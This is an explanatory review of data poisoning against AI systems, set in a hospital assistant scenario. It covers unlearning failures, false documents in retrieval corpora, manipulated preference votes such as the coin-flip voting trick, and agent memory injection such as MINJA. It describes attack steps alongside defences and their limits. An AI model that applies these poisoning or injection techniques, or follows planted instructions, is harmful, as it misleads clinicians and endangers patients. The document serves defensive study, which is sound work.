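Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that retraining may bring the backdoor back if the list of poisoned data is incomplete. A developer who found 150 of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would probably be safe after retraining, since the remaining 100 would be too few to create a backdoor, but one who found 250 of 500 probably would not, since 250 would remain.

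Returning to an earlier version is faster, if the hospital kept one and knows when the poisoning began. If the dishonest labeller started in March, the model from February is free of that labeller's work. The hospital would lose anything useful the model had learned since then, and it would have to remove the false labels before the next training run to avoid poisoning the model again. The attack could be hard to date because a backdoor may sit unused for months. Rollback also can't remove poison that came with the supplier's original model, since every saved version contains it.

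### Can a model unlearn poison?

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model with much less computation than retraining. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted, but removing the influence of poisoned data seems an obvious use too.

In an early test, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reported that unlearning and fine-tuning could reduce the damage from false labels, but no method removed it completely. With 10,000 falsified labels, no method repaired the model adequately.

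Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight newer unlearning methods under conditions that favoured the defender. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the computing used in the original training. The models were GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks included gradient matching, a backdoor triggered by a chosen word, and poison meant to lower overall accuracy.

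No method worked as well as retraining across all the attacks. The simplest, continuing to train on the clean data, repaired most of the general damage. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 percent, compared with about 89 percent for retraining. But it mostly failed against targeted attacks, even though overall accuracy looked normal. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, had some success against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the general attack, it reduced the image classifier to random guessing.

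Standard tests could easily have missed these failures. Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training images, unlearned those images, and checked whether the model's behaviour was still correlated with the noise. The correlation remained for all the unlearning methods, although most had passed a common privacy test for whether an example was in the training data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than clean ones do, so undoing them takes more steps than the computing limit allows. They also seem to move the parameters in a different direction. If poison has moved the model north and clean data can only move it east or west, more training on clean data won't bring it back. The evidence for both explanations comes from much simpler models than those in the main tests. Still, the second could help explain why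 backdoors often survive ordinary training, while Souly and colleagues were able to weaken their German backdoor with examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour.

Later work has mostly confirmed that results depend on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the defender knew exactly which data was poisoned, and found that success varied significantly with the type of poison and the setting. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the defender has found less than 80 percent of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's method, which was designed for this case, removed more of the poison's effect than the earlier method it builds on and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

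*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, reporting near-complete removal across a range of backdoors with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Its method creates inputs that imitate the backdoor's trigger but keep their original content, and uses them to train the model to stop responding to the trigger. This is compatible with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, since the method trains directly against the unwanted behaviour and addresses only backdoors, whereas an attack on one particular patient's message has no trigger to imitate.

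*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearning can leave traces even when all the data is clean. After unlearning, models recognised slightly altered versions of the deleted examples more often than retrained models did.

Unlearning can even activate an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues, in *Hidden Poison*, describe an attacker who submits poison along with examples that cancel its effect. The model behaves normally until the operator deletes the canceling examples at the attacker's request. At the hospital, a patient could send invented emergencies containing an odd phrase, along with routine messages containing the same phrase, and later demand the deletion of the routine ones. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) tested a similar attack on image classifiers, and in some cases the backdoor's success rate more than doubled after unlearning. A hospital that accepts deletion requests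 would therefore have to retest its model after carrying them out, even if the model had passed every earlier test.

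## How do false documents in the evidence corpus change answers, and can they be detected?

The hospital can repair a poisoned evidence corpus more easily than a poisoned model, because deleting a false page requires no retraining. But an attacker can also poison the corpus more easily, since that requires no access to training data.

### How a false dose reaches a clinician

Suppose the maximum dose of a drug is 40 mg a day, and someone with write access adds a page listing it as 80 mg to the guideline folder. When a clinician asks for the maximum dose, the assistant retrieves five passages, and the language model answers from them.

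The search must therefore rank the false passage among the top five, and the model must base its answer on that passage rather than on the other four. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, but it defines the second more narrowly, requiring only that the model give the wrong answer when the false text is the only passage provided.

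The experiments show why an attacker needs text that both ranks high in the search and contains a false answer. On one set of questions, texts that closely matched the question but contained no false answer took all five places in the search results, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 3 percent of the time. False texts not adapted to the search took about half the places and succeeded 69 percent of the time. On another set, the same kind of unadapted text took nearly every place and always succeeded, so an attacker can sometimes succeed with relevant false text without adapting it to the search.

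Whether the search returns the false dose also depends on what else is in the folder. If a dozen pages discuss the drug's maximum dose, the false passage may not make the top five. But if the drug is rare and only one genuine page mentions its dose, the search will probably return both that page and the false one, and the model has to choose between them.

### False articles among a million passages

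*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect of adding false versions of real articles to a corpus. The study used a million Wikipedia passages and factual questions from SQuAD, a standard test set. For each question, a search engine fetched five passages and a reading model picked out the answer.

Paid workers wrote some of the false passages by changing dates, places and other facts in the originals. A language model produced the rest by replacing names or phrases. In most tests, the workers and the model made these changes without access to the test questions. In one, the model replaced the exact words that answered the questions. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers for five reading models.

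| False passages added | Number | Share of corpus | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 56.7% |
| Written by people | 2,023 | 0.2% | 52.3% |
| Written by people and by the model | about 40,000 | 4% | 44.4% |
| Aimed at the test questions | 10,101 | 1% | 26.5% |

The damage depended far more on whether the attacker knew the questions than on the amount of poisoned text. The targeted passages made up a quarter as much of the corpus as the largest untargeted set but caused well over twice the damage.

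A more accurate search engine didn't protect against false passages. On the clean corpus, switching from word matching to an embedding-based search raised the best reading model's score from 62.3 to 67.5 percent. With the largest untargeted set of false passages, the score was lower with the embedding search (45.5 percent) than with word matching (48.1 percent). Pan and colleagues suggest that a more accurate search also finds more of the false passages, since these are just as relevant as the true ones.

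The false passages also misled people. Crowd workers answered 87 percent of questions correctly when they read the real passage alongside three unrelated ones, but only 69 percent when the other three were false versions of it. The best reading model fell from 87 to 75 percent. Clinicians would know more about drugs than crowd workers know about random Wikipedia topics, but showing them the retrieved passages may not be enough to protect them from a plausible error. Most SQuAD questions are easy to attack because they ask for a single fact, but a question about a maximum dose also asks for a single fact.

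### Five texts per question

Zou and colleagues tested language models that write their own answers. The attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, then added five false texts to a corpus of millions. In this setting, the attacker couldn't read the corpus or query the search system or the answering model. The tests used 100 questions from each of three collections, and the search system retrieved five texts per question.

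The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "plain RAG" column covers eight language models. Self-RAG uses a model trained to judge when retrieved text is useful and to review its own answers. CRAG adds a separate program that rates the retrieved texts. The agent can search several times before answering.

| Questions | Texts in corpus | Plain RAG | Self-RAG | CRAG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
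| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 88–97 | 77 | 78 | 72 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 93–99 | 87 | 76 | 58 |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 89–96 | 73 | 74 | 52 |

The share of false texts in the corpus, five in 2.7 million or about 0.0002 percent, has little to do with the result because the assistant read only five texts, and the attacker had written 89 to 100 percent of those on average. The model rarely had to choose between true and false evidence, so the main findings mostly show how easily false texts can fill the search results.

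When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question instead of five, only about a tenth of them were false, but the attack still worked on 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with one false passage among ten. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer to 80 percent of questions about recent news, but to only 37 percent of those from Natural Questions. The model's own knowledge may explain part of the gap, because without retrieved passages it correctly answered 8 percent of the news questions and 30 percent of the others.

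An accuracy check would be unlikely to reveal the attack. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The false texts appeared in the search results for 0.3 percent of these questions and changed none of the answers.

Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, describe two other attacks. CPA-RAG reportedly succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against commercial RAG services. Phantom uses a single document that causes misbehaviour only when a certain phrase appears in the user's question. It is in effect a backdoor stored in the corpus, so scanning the model's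 parameters for a trigger wouldn't find it.

It is less clear how well today's leading models resist these attacks. Zou and colleagues' tests used models released by 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, includes GPT-5-mini, but its default answering model is Mistral-7B. Newer models may be better at detecting contradictions between passages, but that wouldn't help much when every passage they receive is false.

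### False links in a knowledge graph

An evidence corpus can also include a knowledge graph, which software often builds by extracting links from papers, such as a link between a drug and a disease it treats. A false paper could therefore add a false link to the graph. The link is harder to judge than the paper because it usually omits the study's size, methods and uncertainties.

As in document search, rare subjects are probably the easiest to attack. Suppose the software ranks drugs for a disease by how many papers link the two. One false paper would rarely matter for a drug that 400 genuine papers already link to the disease, but it could put an unlisted drug at the top of the list for a little-studied disease.

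Alber and colleagues' check on medical answers also relies on such a graph, so a false link could let a false claim pass. The hospital could store the source papers with each link and ignore links supported by only one paper, but it would then lose some genuine findings about rare diseases.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing the network's domains.

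Researchers disagree about how often this affects answers. Some audits found that chatbots often repeated the network's claims, while a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found this was rare and attributed it to gaps in reliable coverage. The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. If an auditor asks about an obscure event that only the network has covered, a search may return nothing else, so the network's documents are retrieved without any effort to manipulate the search. A question about a well-known event would bring up many competing sources.

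A chatbot may also cite a page to reject its claim, so a citation doesn't show that the answer accepted the claim. A repeated claim doesn't prove that an attack worked either, since chatbots can repeat errors that nobody planted for them. For example, Xiang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages.

The network's articles could reach a chatbot through retrieval, such as a live search, or through training. Blocking the site would immediately stop the chatbot from retrieving the articles, but it wouldn't remove claims the model had already learned in training. To help identify the route, an auditor could ask the same questions with search turned off. Claims that disappear probably came from retrieval, while those that remain must have come from the model itself, though not necessarily from that network's pages. A citation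 suggests retrieval but doesn't prove it, because language models can also produce web addresses from memory.

### Checking pages before they enter the corpus

A hospital controls its guideline folder much more closely than a search company controls the web, so it can check each page before the assistant uses it. A 2019 IBM patent by Byron, Feirouz and colleagues, *Automated curation of documents in a corpus for a cognitive computing system*, describes one way to do this. The software assigns a new document to a category and asks the system questions already stored for that category. It then parses the sentences and checks the new document against each existing one for contradictions. It gives each contradiction a confidence score and shows a person the conflicting passages side by side.

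This could work well against the false dose. If the hospital has stored a question about the drug's maximum dose, the software would report that the new page lists 80 mg and the old one 40 mg. A pharmacist could determine which is correct within a minute.

The patent's stated purpose is to resolve contradictions between documents, not to stop attackers. A false page passes if it contradicts nothing, for instance because it covers a drug that no other page mentions. It also passes if nobody has stored the relevant question. If the false page entered the corpus first, the software would flag the correct one. Genuine updates would trigger warnings too, because a new guideline usually contradicts the old one. A reviewer who sees dozens of these warnings a week may start approving the flagged pages without much thought.

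Knowing a document's source can settle some of these conflicts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved content came from and isolating that content from the rest of the system. The pharmacist would then know whether the 80 mg page came from the drug's manufacturer or from an account that had never edited a guideline before.

### Filters for odd or repeated text

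Automatic text filters did poorly in Zou and colleagues' tests. One filter removed exact duplicates by comparing cryptographic hashes of the texts. It had no effect on the attack because the five false texts for each question were worded differently. A filter for near-duplicates might catch some of them, but it could also remove genuine guidelines on the same drug because they would resemble each other.

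Another filter looked for unpredictable text, measured by its perplexity. It couldn't catch most of the false texts without also flagging a large share of the clean ones, probably because a language model had written much of the false text and it read normally. It is unclear how the team calculated perplexity, though. They say they used OpenAI's cl100k_base, but this is a tokeniser, which only splits text into pieces and doesn't assign the probabilities that perplexity requires.

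Zou and colleagues also had a language model reword each question before the search, in case the false texts matched only the original wording. On Natural Questions, this reduced the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 percent. The false texts were about the same subject as the question, so most of them still matched the new wording.

*RevPRAG* (2024) analyses the answering model's activations to recognise when poisoned passages have influenced an answer. This doesn't rely on the passages' style, but a hospital that rents its model couldn't use the method because it has no access to the activations.

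### Ten passages, three of them false

Xiang and colleagues accept that some false passages will get through and try to limit the effect of each one. Their system, RobustRAG, gives the language model one passage at a time and combines the answers, so a false passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. This resembles partition voting, but it divides the retrieved passages instead of the training data, so the hospital needs only one model.

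Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the drug, and three falsely give the maximum dose as 80 mg. Of the seven genuine passages, four give 40 mg and three don't mention a maximum, so the model answers "I don't know" for those three. The vote is four to three for 40 mg, and the clinician gets the right answer. If only two genuine passages gave the dose, 80 mg would win three to two, even though most of the passages were genuine.

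Xiang and colleagues test whether an answer is guaranteed by checking whether the attacker's votes could change the result from the genuine passages. With three false passages, the correct answer is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than three votes among the other seven. Here it leads by four votes to none, so no three false passages could change the answer. If one of the three passages that gave no answer were instead an old guideline recommending 30 mg, the lead would fall to three, and an attacker whose passages also gave 30 mg could force a tie. The answer would no longer be guaranteed, although the attacker who wrote 80 mg would still lose.

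This calculation requires knowing which passages are genuine and what the right answer is, so a developer can do it on test questions, but the hospital can't do it for each new answer.

Simple voting works when the possible answers are fixed in advance. For written answers, RobustRAG can collect the keywords from each separate answer, count each word once per answer, and keep those whose count is at least

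μ = min(α · n, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and α and β are settings the developer chooses. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

With the settings used for short answers (α = 0.2 and β = 3), the hospital's example has n = 7 and μ = 1.4. "40 mg" appears four times and "80 mg" three times, so both pass the filter and the model has to choose between them. Raising α to 0.5 and β to 4 gives μ = 3.5, which removes the false dose. But if only two genuine passages gave the correct dose, n would be 5 and μ would be 2.5, and the stricter filter would keep only the false dose.

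Another version of RobustRAG combines the answers one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when given each passage separately. No passage can add more than 1 to any total, which limits the attacker's influence much as counting each keyword once per passage does.

The main tests of RobustRAG gave Mistral-7B and Llama 2 ten passages from Google Search, one of them false. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer against any single false passage for 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of questions with short written answers. Against the PoisonedRAG attack on news questions, it cut Mistral-7B's rate of false answers from 80 percent to between 11 and 15 percent. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same in most tests, but answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

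RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are false. An attacker who added five texts per question, as in Zou and colleagues' main tests, could reach that number. RobustRAG therefore works best alongside controls that keep most false pages out of the search results.

It also handles questions badly when the answer depends on more than one passage. If one page gives the usual dose of a drug and another explains how to reduce it for kidney disease, neither page alone gives the dose for a patient with kidney disease. Putting passages into small groups helps, but it lets each false passage affect a larger share of the answers. With five groups of two, three false passages could corrupt three of the five answers.

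*PRA-RAG* faces a similar trade-off. It draws several sets of three passages from those retrieved and combines the results. By default it retrieves eight passages and makes one of them false (20 percent, rounded down), so about 63 percent of the possible sets of three contain no false text. With three false passages among ten, only 29 percent would.

### A defence that lowered the score

Apurba and colleagues tested a defence on a system that detects attacks on computer networks. The system compares each new connection with a corpus of 2,000 labelled records of past traffic, gives Mistral-7B the five most similar records, and asks it to classify the connection as harmless or as one of nine types of attack. To poison the corpus, the researchers copied records of attacks, relabelled the copies as harmless and added them to the corpus.

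The defence moves suspicious records down the search results. Its main check compares a record's embedding with the average for each class. A record labelled harmless is suspicious if its embedding is closest to the average for a type of attack. Two other checks flag records that are too unlike the query and records containing text that resembles a prompt injection.

The table gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) averaged over the ten classes. Without poison or defence, the system scored 0.270. The last two columns compare each result with that score.

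| Poison added, as a share of the corpus | Score without defence | Score with defence | Share of clean score kept without defence | Share kept with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 98% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 90% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 74% | 69% |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 62% | 57% |

The paper describes the last column as "recovery". At the highest poisoning rate, recovery was 57 percent, but the undefended system kept 62 percent. The defence did slightly better than no defence at 1 percent poison, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. From 5 percent upwards, the defence made no difference or did harm.

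Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can lower the score, and suggest that moving records down the list also displaces useful clean ones. When they tested the checks separately at 10 percent poison, the main check lowered the score from 0.222 to 0.210 and the other two left it unchanged. They calibrated the defence on clean records, which an operator with a poisoned corpus might not have.

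The system performed poorly even before the attack. On the same queries, a conventional classifier scored 0.678. These results don't rule out the defence for other uses, because it might behave differently in a system whose search usually finds the right records.

Prompt injection succeeded less often when the model read several records instead of one. When it read a single record containing a hidden instruction, the attacker got the desired answer 35 to 55 percent of the time. Adding four clean records reduced the rate to between 0.6 and 2.4 percent, even without a defence. Relabelling one or two records in the whole corpus had no effect on the score. However, those records weren't aimed at particular queries, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that attacks can succeed with one text per question.

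### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Suppose a pharmacist notices the 80 mg answer. If the assistant logs the passages it used for each answer, the hospital has only a handful to check. Staff can remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. If the answer changes to 40 mg, the removed passage was probably responsible.

That test can fail when there are several false passages. If there are three, removing any one leaves two others, and the answer may stay at 80 mg. Answering from each passage separately makes the search easier, because the hospital can see which passages produce the false dose on their own. Apurba and colleagues describe RAGForensics as the first system designed to trace a wrong answer to the poisoned documents in a corpus.

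Tracing begins only after somebody notices an error, and most errors are not caused by poisoning. The model may have misread a correct page, or the page may be out of date. Zou and colleagues consider checking every such error by hand too slow to be practical. A hospital could limit the work by investigating only errors that might harm a patient, such as wrong doses.

Once the hospital has found the false page, it can check the page's provenance record to see who added the page and what else that person changed. It can also use the assistant's log to find other answers that drew on the page and warn the clinicians who received them.

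## How can user feedback and stored memory be poisoned, and how is that detected?

The hospital assistant's ratings and saved notes change every day, whereas a page in the guideline folder changes only when somebody edits it. An attacker who fails to poison one update can try again at the next, and can question the assistant in between to see what worked.

### Fourteen false ratings

Suppose clinicians rate each guideline for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the assistant uses the scores to rank its search results. It keeps a running average in which each new rating gets 5 percent of the weight:

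new score = 0.95 · old score + 0.05 · new rating

Every rating shrinks the weight of all the earlier ones by a twentieth. After k false ratings in a row, the false ratings supply this share of the score:

1 − 0.95^k

Thirteen consecutive false ratings supply 48.7 percent of the total weight, and fourteen supply 51.2 percent. Fourteen therefore outweigh all earlier honest ratings, whether there were a hundred or a million. In a plain average with 1,000 honest ratings, the same fourteen would count for 1.4 percent.

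If each new rating got 1 percent of the weight, the attacker would need 69 in a row to make up half the score. But when a guideline goes out of date, clinicians would also need 69 ratings for their new opinion to count that much.

An attacker can get around a filter on extreme ratings by lowering a score gradually. Without the filter, ten ratings of 0 would pull a guideline's score from 8 to below 5. If the assistant rejects any rating more than 2 points from the current score, the attacker can submit ratings exactly 2 points below it. Each lowers the score by 0.1, so it reaches 5 after thirty ratings. Honest ratings of 8 would pull the score back up, but the filter starts rejecting them once the score falls below 6.

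### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft designed its 2016 chatbot Tay to learn from conversations with Twitter users. NIST and the textbook chapter *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* (Maaroof, 2025) both report that users corrupted it within a day, and the chapter adds that they got it to make racist statements. How this happened is more of an inference, because a screenshot of an offensive tweet doesn't reveal whether Tay had learned to say such things or was repeating a user's words. Similar tweets to people who had never raised the subject would be better evidence of learning.

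The evidence on Gmail is weaker. In the usual account, spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail so that the filter would learn to accept it. The email campaigns that NIST lists support the claim that people tried this. Showing that the filter learned from them would require figures for how much spam got through before and after the campaigns.

Maaroof also describes a man who pulled 99 smartphones through the streets in a handcart and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. The jam presumably disappeared from the map soon after he left, because a traffic map has to discard old readings quickly. The running average also gives old ratings less weight as new ones arrive, so fourteen honest ratings after the attack would cut the false share from 51 to 25 percent.

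### Attacks on a model that never stops training

An attacker who poisons a batch of training data has to predict the outcome of a whole training run. If the model updates after every few examples, the attacker can plan one step at a time. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, write the problem as

choose x to maximise A(w′), where w′ = w − η · ∇L(x, w)

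Here w and w′ are the model's parameters before and after the update, x is the poisoned example, L is the loss on x, and η is the learning rate. As before, A measures how well the model serves the attacker.

The attacker doesn't know exactly which genuine examples will arrive in between, so poison designed for one state of the model may not work on the next. Collinge and colleagues therefore designed each poisoned example against a model trained on a random sample of the data plus the poison made so far. They assumed the attacker had the defender's training data.

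In a test on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with poison making up 10 percent of the incoming examples, the attack raised confusion between 6s and 9s from 12 to 25 percent. The first defence skips any example whose label the current model assigns a very low probability, below 0.1 in this test. It completely removed the effect of the attack and did no visible harm when there was no attack.

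Unlike digits, however, diseases change. Suppose a new infection begins with a mild rash. The urgency classifier gives these messages a 0.05 probability of being urgent, so when a nurse corrects them, the filter discards the corrections. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold makes it harder to adapt to real changes. They also expect attackers to respond with subtler, more persistent poison.

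Their second defence runs two classifiers, one that learns quickly and one that learns a thousand times more slowly, and mixes their outputs:

output = λ · fast + (1 − λ) · slow

The system adjusts λ according to which classifier does better on 200 clean examples. Before the attack, λ was 0.92, its highest permitted value. During an attack with 17 percent poison, it fell to 0.08 and the slow classifier took over. It returned to 0.92 once the fast classifier had recovered. This preserves quick learning when there is no attack, but only if the clean examples are up to date. If they predate the new infection, the classifier that has learned about it won't score any higher on them for having done so.

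### Catching slow poisoning

A patient attacker can keep each step small. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks*, Valtorta, Alsuwat and colleagues (2019) propose a detector with one layer for sudden attacks and another for slow ones. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that links two facts, such as smoking and bronchitis, when one directly affects the probability of the other. Software can learn these links from patient records. In a typical small network, a few contaminated records were enough to corrupt the links.

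The first layer applies the idea behind RONI, the test that rejects training examples that do harm. It flags incoming data as potentially malicious if learning from it would change the network. The second layer looks for records that conflict with the *original* network, even if none of them changes anything alone. A common measure of conflict compares how likely the findings would be if they were unrelated with how likely the network considers them together:

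conflict = log [ P(a) · P(b) / P(a and b) ]

If two findings have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 and are independent, they occur together 6 percent of the time. If the network gives them a joint probability of only 1 percent, a record containing both has a positive conflict. One such record is weak evidence of poisoning, but if they keep arriving, it suggests that somebody is trying to make the network learn a different link.

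Valtorta and colleagues report that the detector works against both kinds of attack. The second layer's reference stays fixed, which is an advantage over the rating filter that followed the score down from 8. But a real change in the patient population also conflicts with the original network, so somebody has to investigate and decide when to replace the network.

### Votes that teach a language model false facts

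Some developers train a language model using a *reward model*, which learns to predict which answers people choose. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on those choices. An attacker can flip some of the recorded choices or add new ones.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows why flips can be easy to plan. For a pair of answers, DPO's loss is −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z measures how much the model has moved towards the preferred answer. In a simplified model called log-linear, z equals θ · v plus a constant, where θ is the model's parameters and v is a fixed list of numbers for that pair. The gradients are then

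correct label: −(1 − σ(z)) · v

flipped label: σ(z) · v

The difference between them is v, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so each flip pushes training by the same amount throughout. The attacker doesn't need to simulate any training to look for a few flips whose pushes add up to the desired direction.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) takes a set of false preferences that steers a reward model and finds another set that has the same effect with fewer flips. Adding new pairs may be less efficient. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of attack may need a large poisoned set, and proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flips. The theory assumes log-linear models, which real language models aren't, so the hospital can't use it to work out how many flips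 would be dangerous.

These attackers can all edit the preference data, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The user can't vote for a false answer until the model gives it. Ordering the model to give it works poorly, because a model that is already certain to produce an answer learns little from a vote for it. The attacker instead asks the model to flip a coin and give the true answer for heads and the false one for tails, then votes for the false one. The prompt also includes the question the attacker wants to affect, so that the effect of the vote carries over to that question.

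A clinician at the hospital could ask the assistant to choose at random between 40 mg and 80 mg, then mark the response as helpful whenever it chose 80 mg. If the supplier trains on these votes, the model could give the false 80 mg dose at every hospital that uses it.

To find the upper limit on how much false knowledge preference training could implant, Hillel and colleagues first put false answers directly into the training data. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false claim in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open-ended ones. For an ordinary user without that direct access, the paper reports that hundreds of interactions were enough to make models repeat false claims in new contexts, write insecure code and produce false financial news.

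The simulations assume that the operator trains on votes without filtering them. They also give the attacker a tenth of the votes, which would be hard to achieve on a popular service. However, the 250-document study suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. An operator could discard votes on answers whose wording came from the prompt. That would remove the coin-flip votes, but also some honest votes from clinicians who had asked the assistant to compare two treatments.

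### A false memory works at once

False votes have no effect until somebody retrains the model, but a false entry in the assistant's memory can change its next answer, because the assistant searches its memory and adds what it finds to the question. The risk is greater for an *agent*, a language model that can also take actions such as sending messages or querying a database.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a strong attacker who can write to the memory and get a trigger phrase into the user's question. The attacker also has the embedding model used to search the memory, though the triggers often worked on other embedding models. The method looks for a phrase that moves any question containing it to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The poisoned records are in the same region, so the search returns them as the nearest matches. Questions without the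 phrase do not move, and accuracy on them fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average.

The abstract gives an average success rate above 80 percent, but the results section gives three different figures. In 81.2 percent of tests, every record retrieved was poisoned. When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4 percent of the time. The final harm, such as a collision in a driving simulation, occurred in 62.6 percent of tests. Some of that harm may have come from the agent's ordinary errors. A hospital-records agent using Llama 3 chose the attacker's action in 8 to 22 percent of cases after successful retrieval, yet the final harm occurred in 66 to 69 percent of tests. Without an attack, that agent got only about a third of its tasks right.

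*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires much less access. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, but the attack assumes that all users share one memory. To make the agent confuse patient A with patient B, the attacker asks a normal question about A and adds that A's data is now saved under B. The agent accepts this claim, includes it in its reasoning, and stores the question and reasoning together. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and keeps reproducing the false step. The memory eventually contains ordinary-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B, which the agent can retrieve when another clinician asks about A.

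The attacker got the false reasoning into the memory in 98.2 percent of attempts and changed the answers to 76.8 percent of victims' questions on average. The share of changed answers ranged from 57 percent for swapped patients to 98.9 percent for products in a simulated web shop. These agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both much older than today's leading models. Increasing the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 68.9 to 31.1 percent in the patient test, but the rate stayed above 80 percent in the medication and shopping tests.

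### Companies that ask to be remembered

Companies are already trying something similar in public. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, some in health care. Free software lets any website add such a button.

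An attacker can do this without access to the memory, as long as a user clicks the link and the assistant accepts pre-filled prompts. Microsoft gives no success rate, but reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. The findings are therefore good evidence that companies are attempting this attack, but little evidence of how many memories they changed.

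### The same poison in five memories

The damage a false memory does depends partly on how the assistant stores its memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) hid one malicious instruction in something an agent read, such as an email, and observed the agent over its next tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session. For the "optimised" column, another language model had rewritten the instruction to suit each memory system. In the last column, the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, and the tasks were more varied.

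| Memory system | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 24.7 | 30.1 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 16.7 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 39.8 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 38.7 | 66.7 | 45.2 |

Four of the five systems stored the plain instruction almost every time, so most of the differences between systems arose after storage. A-MEM retrieved the instruction for 90 percent of later tasks and Graphiti for 33 percent. In one case, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word but returned only short facts extracted from the record, which did not include the instruction.

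On comparable tasks, a long harmless history made every system retrieve poisoned memories less often, probably because more memories were competing for the same retrieval slots. A newly installed assistant with an almost empty memory may therefore be the easiest to poison.

### Limits and delays for ratings

The simplest control is to limit how much any one person can change. If the hospital counts one rating per clinician per day for each guideline, an attacker whose rating arrives among nineteen honest ones accounts for about 5 percent of the running average. Someone with fourteen stolen logins can still submit fourteen ratings in a row. Dong and colleagues argue that coordinated attackers could get around rate limits similarly, though they didn't test this. A similar daily limit on corrections would also slow down experts. If an infection-control nurse recognises a new disease and corrects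 thirty messages in a morning, the classifier would learn from only one of them.

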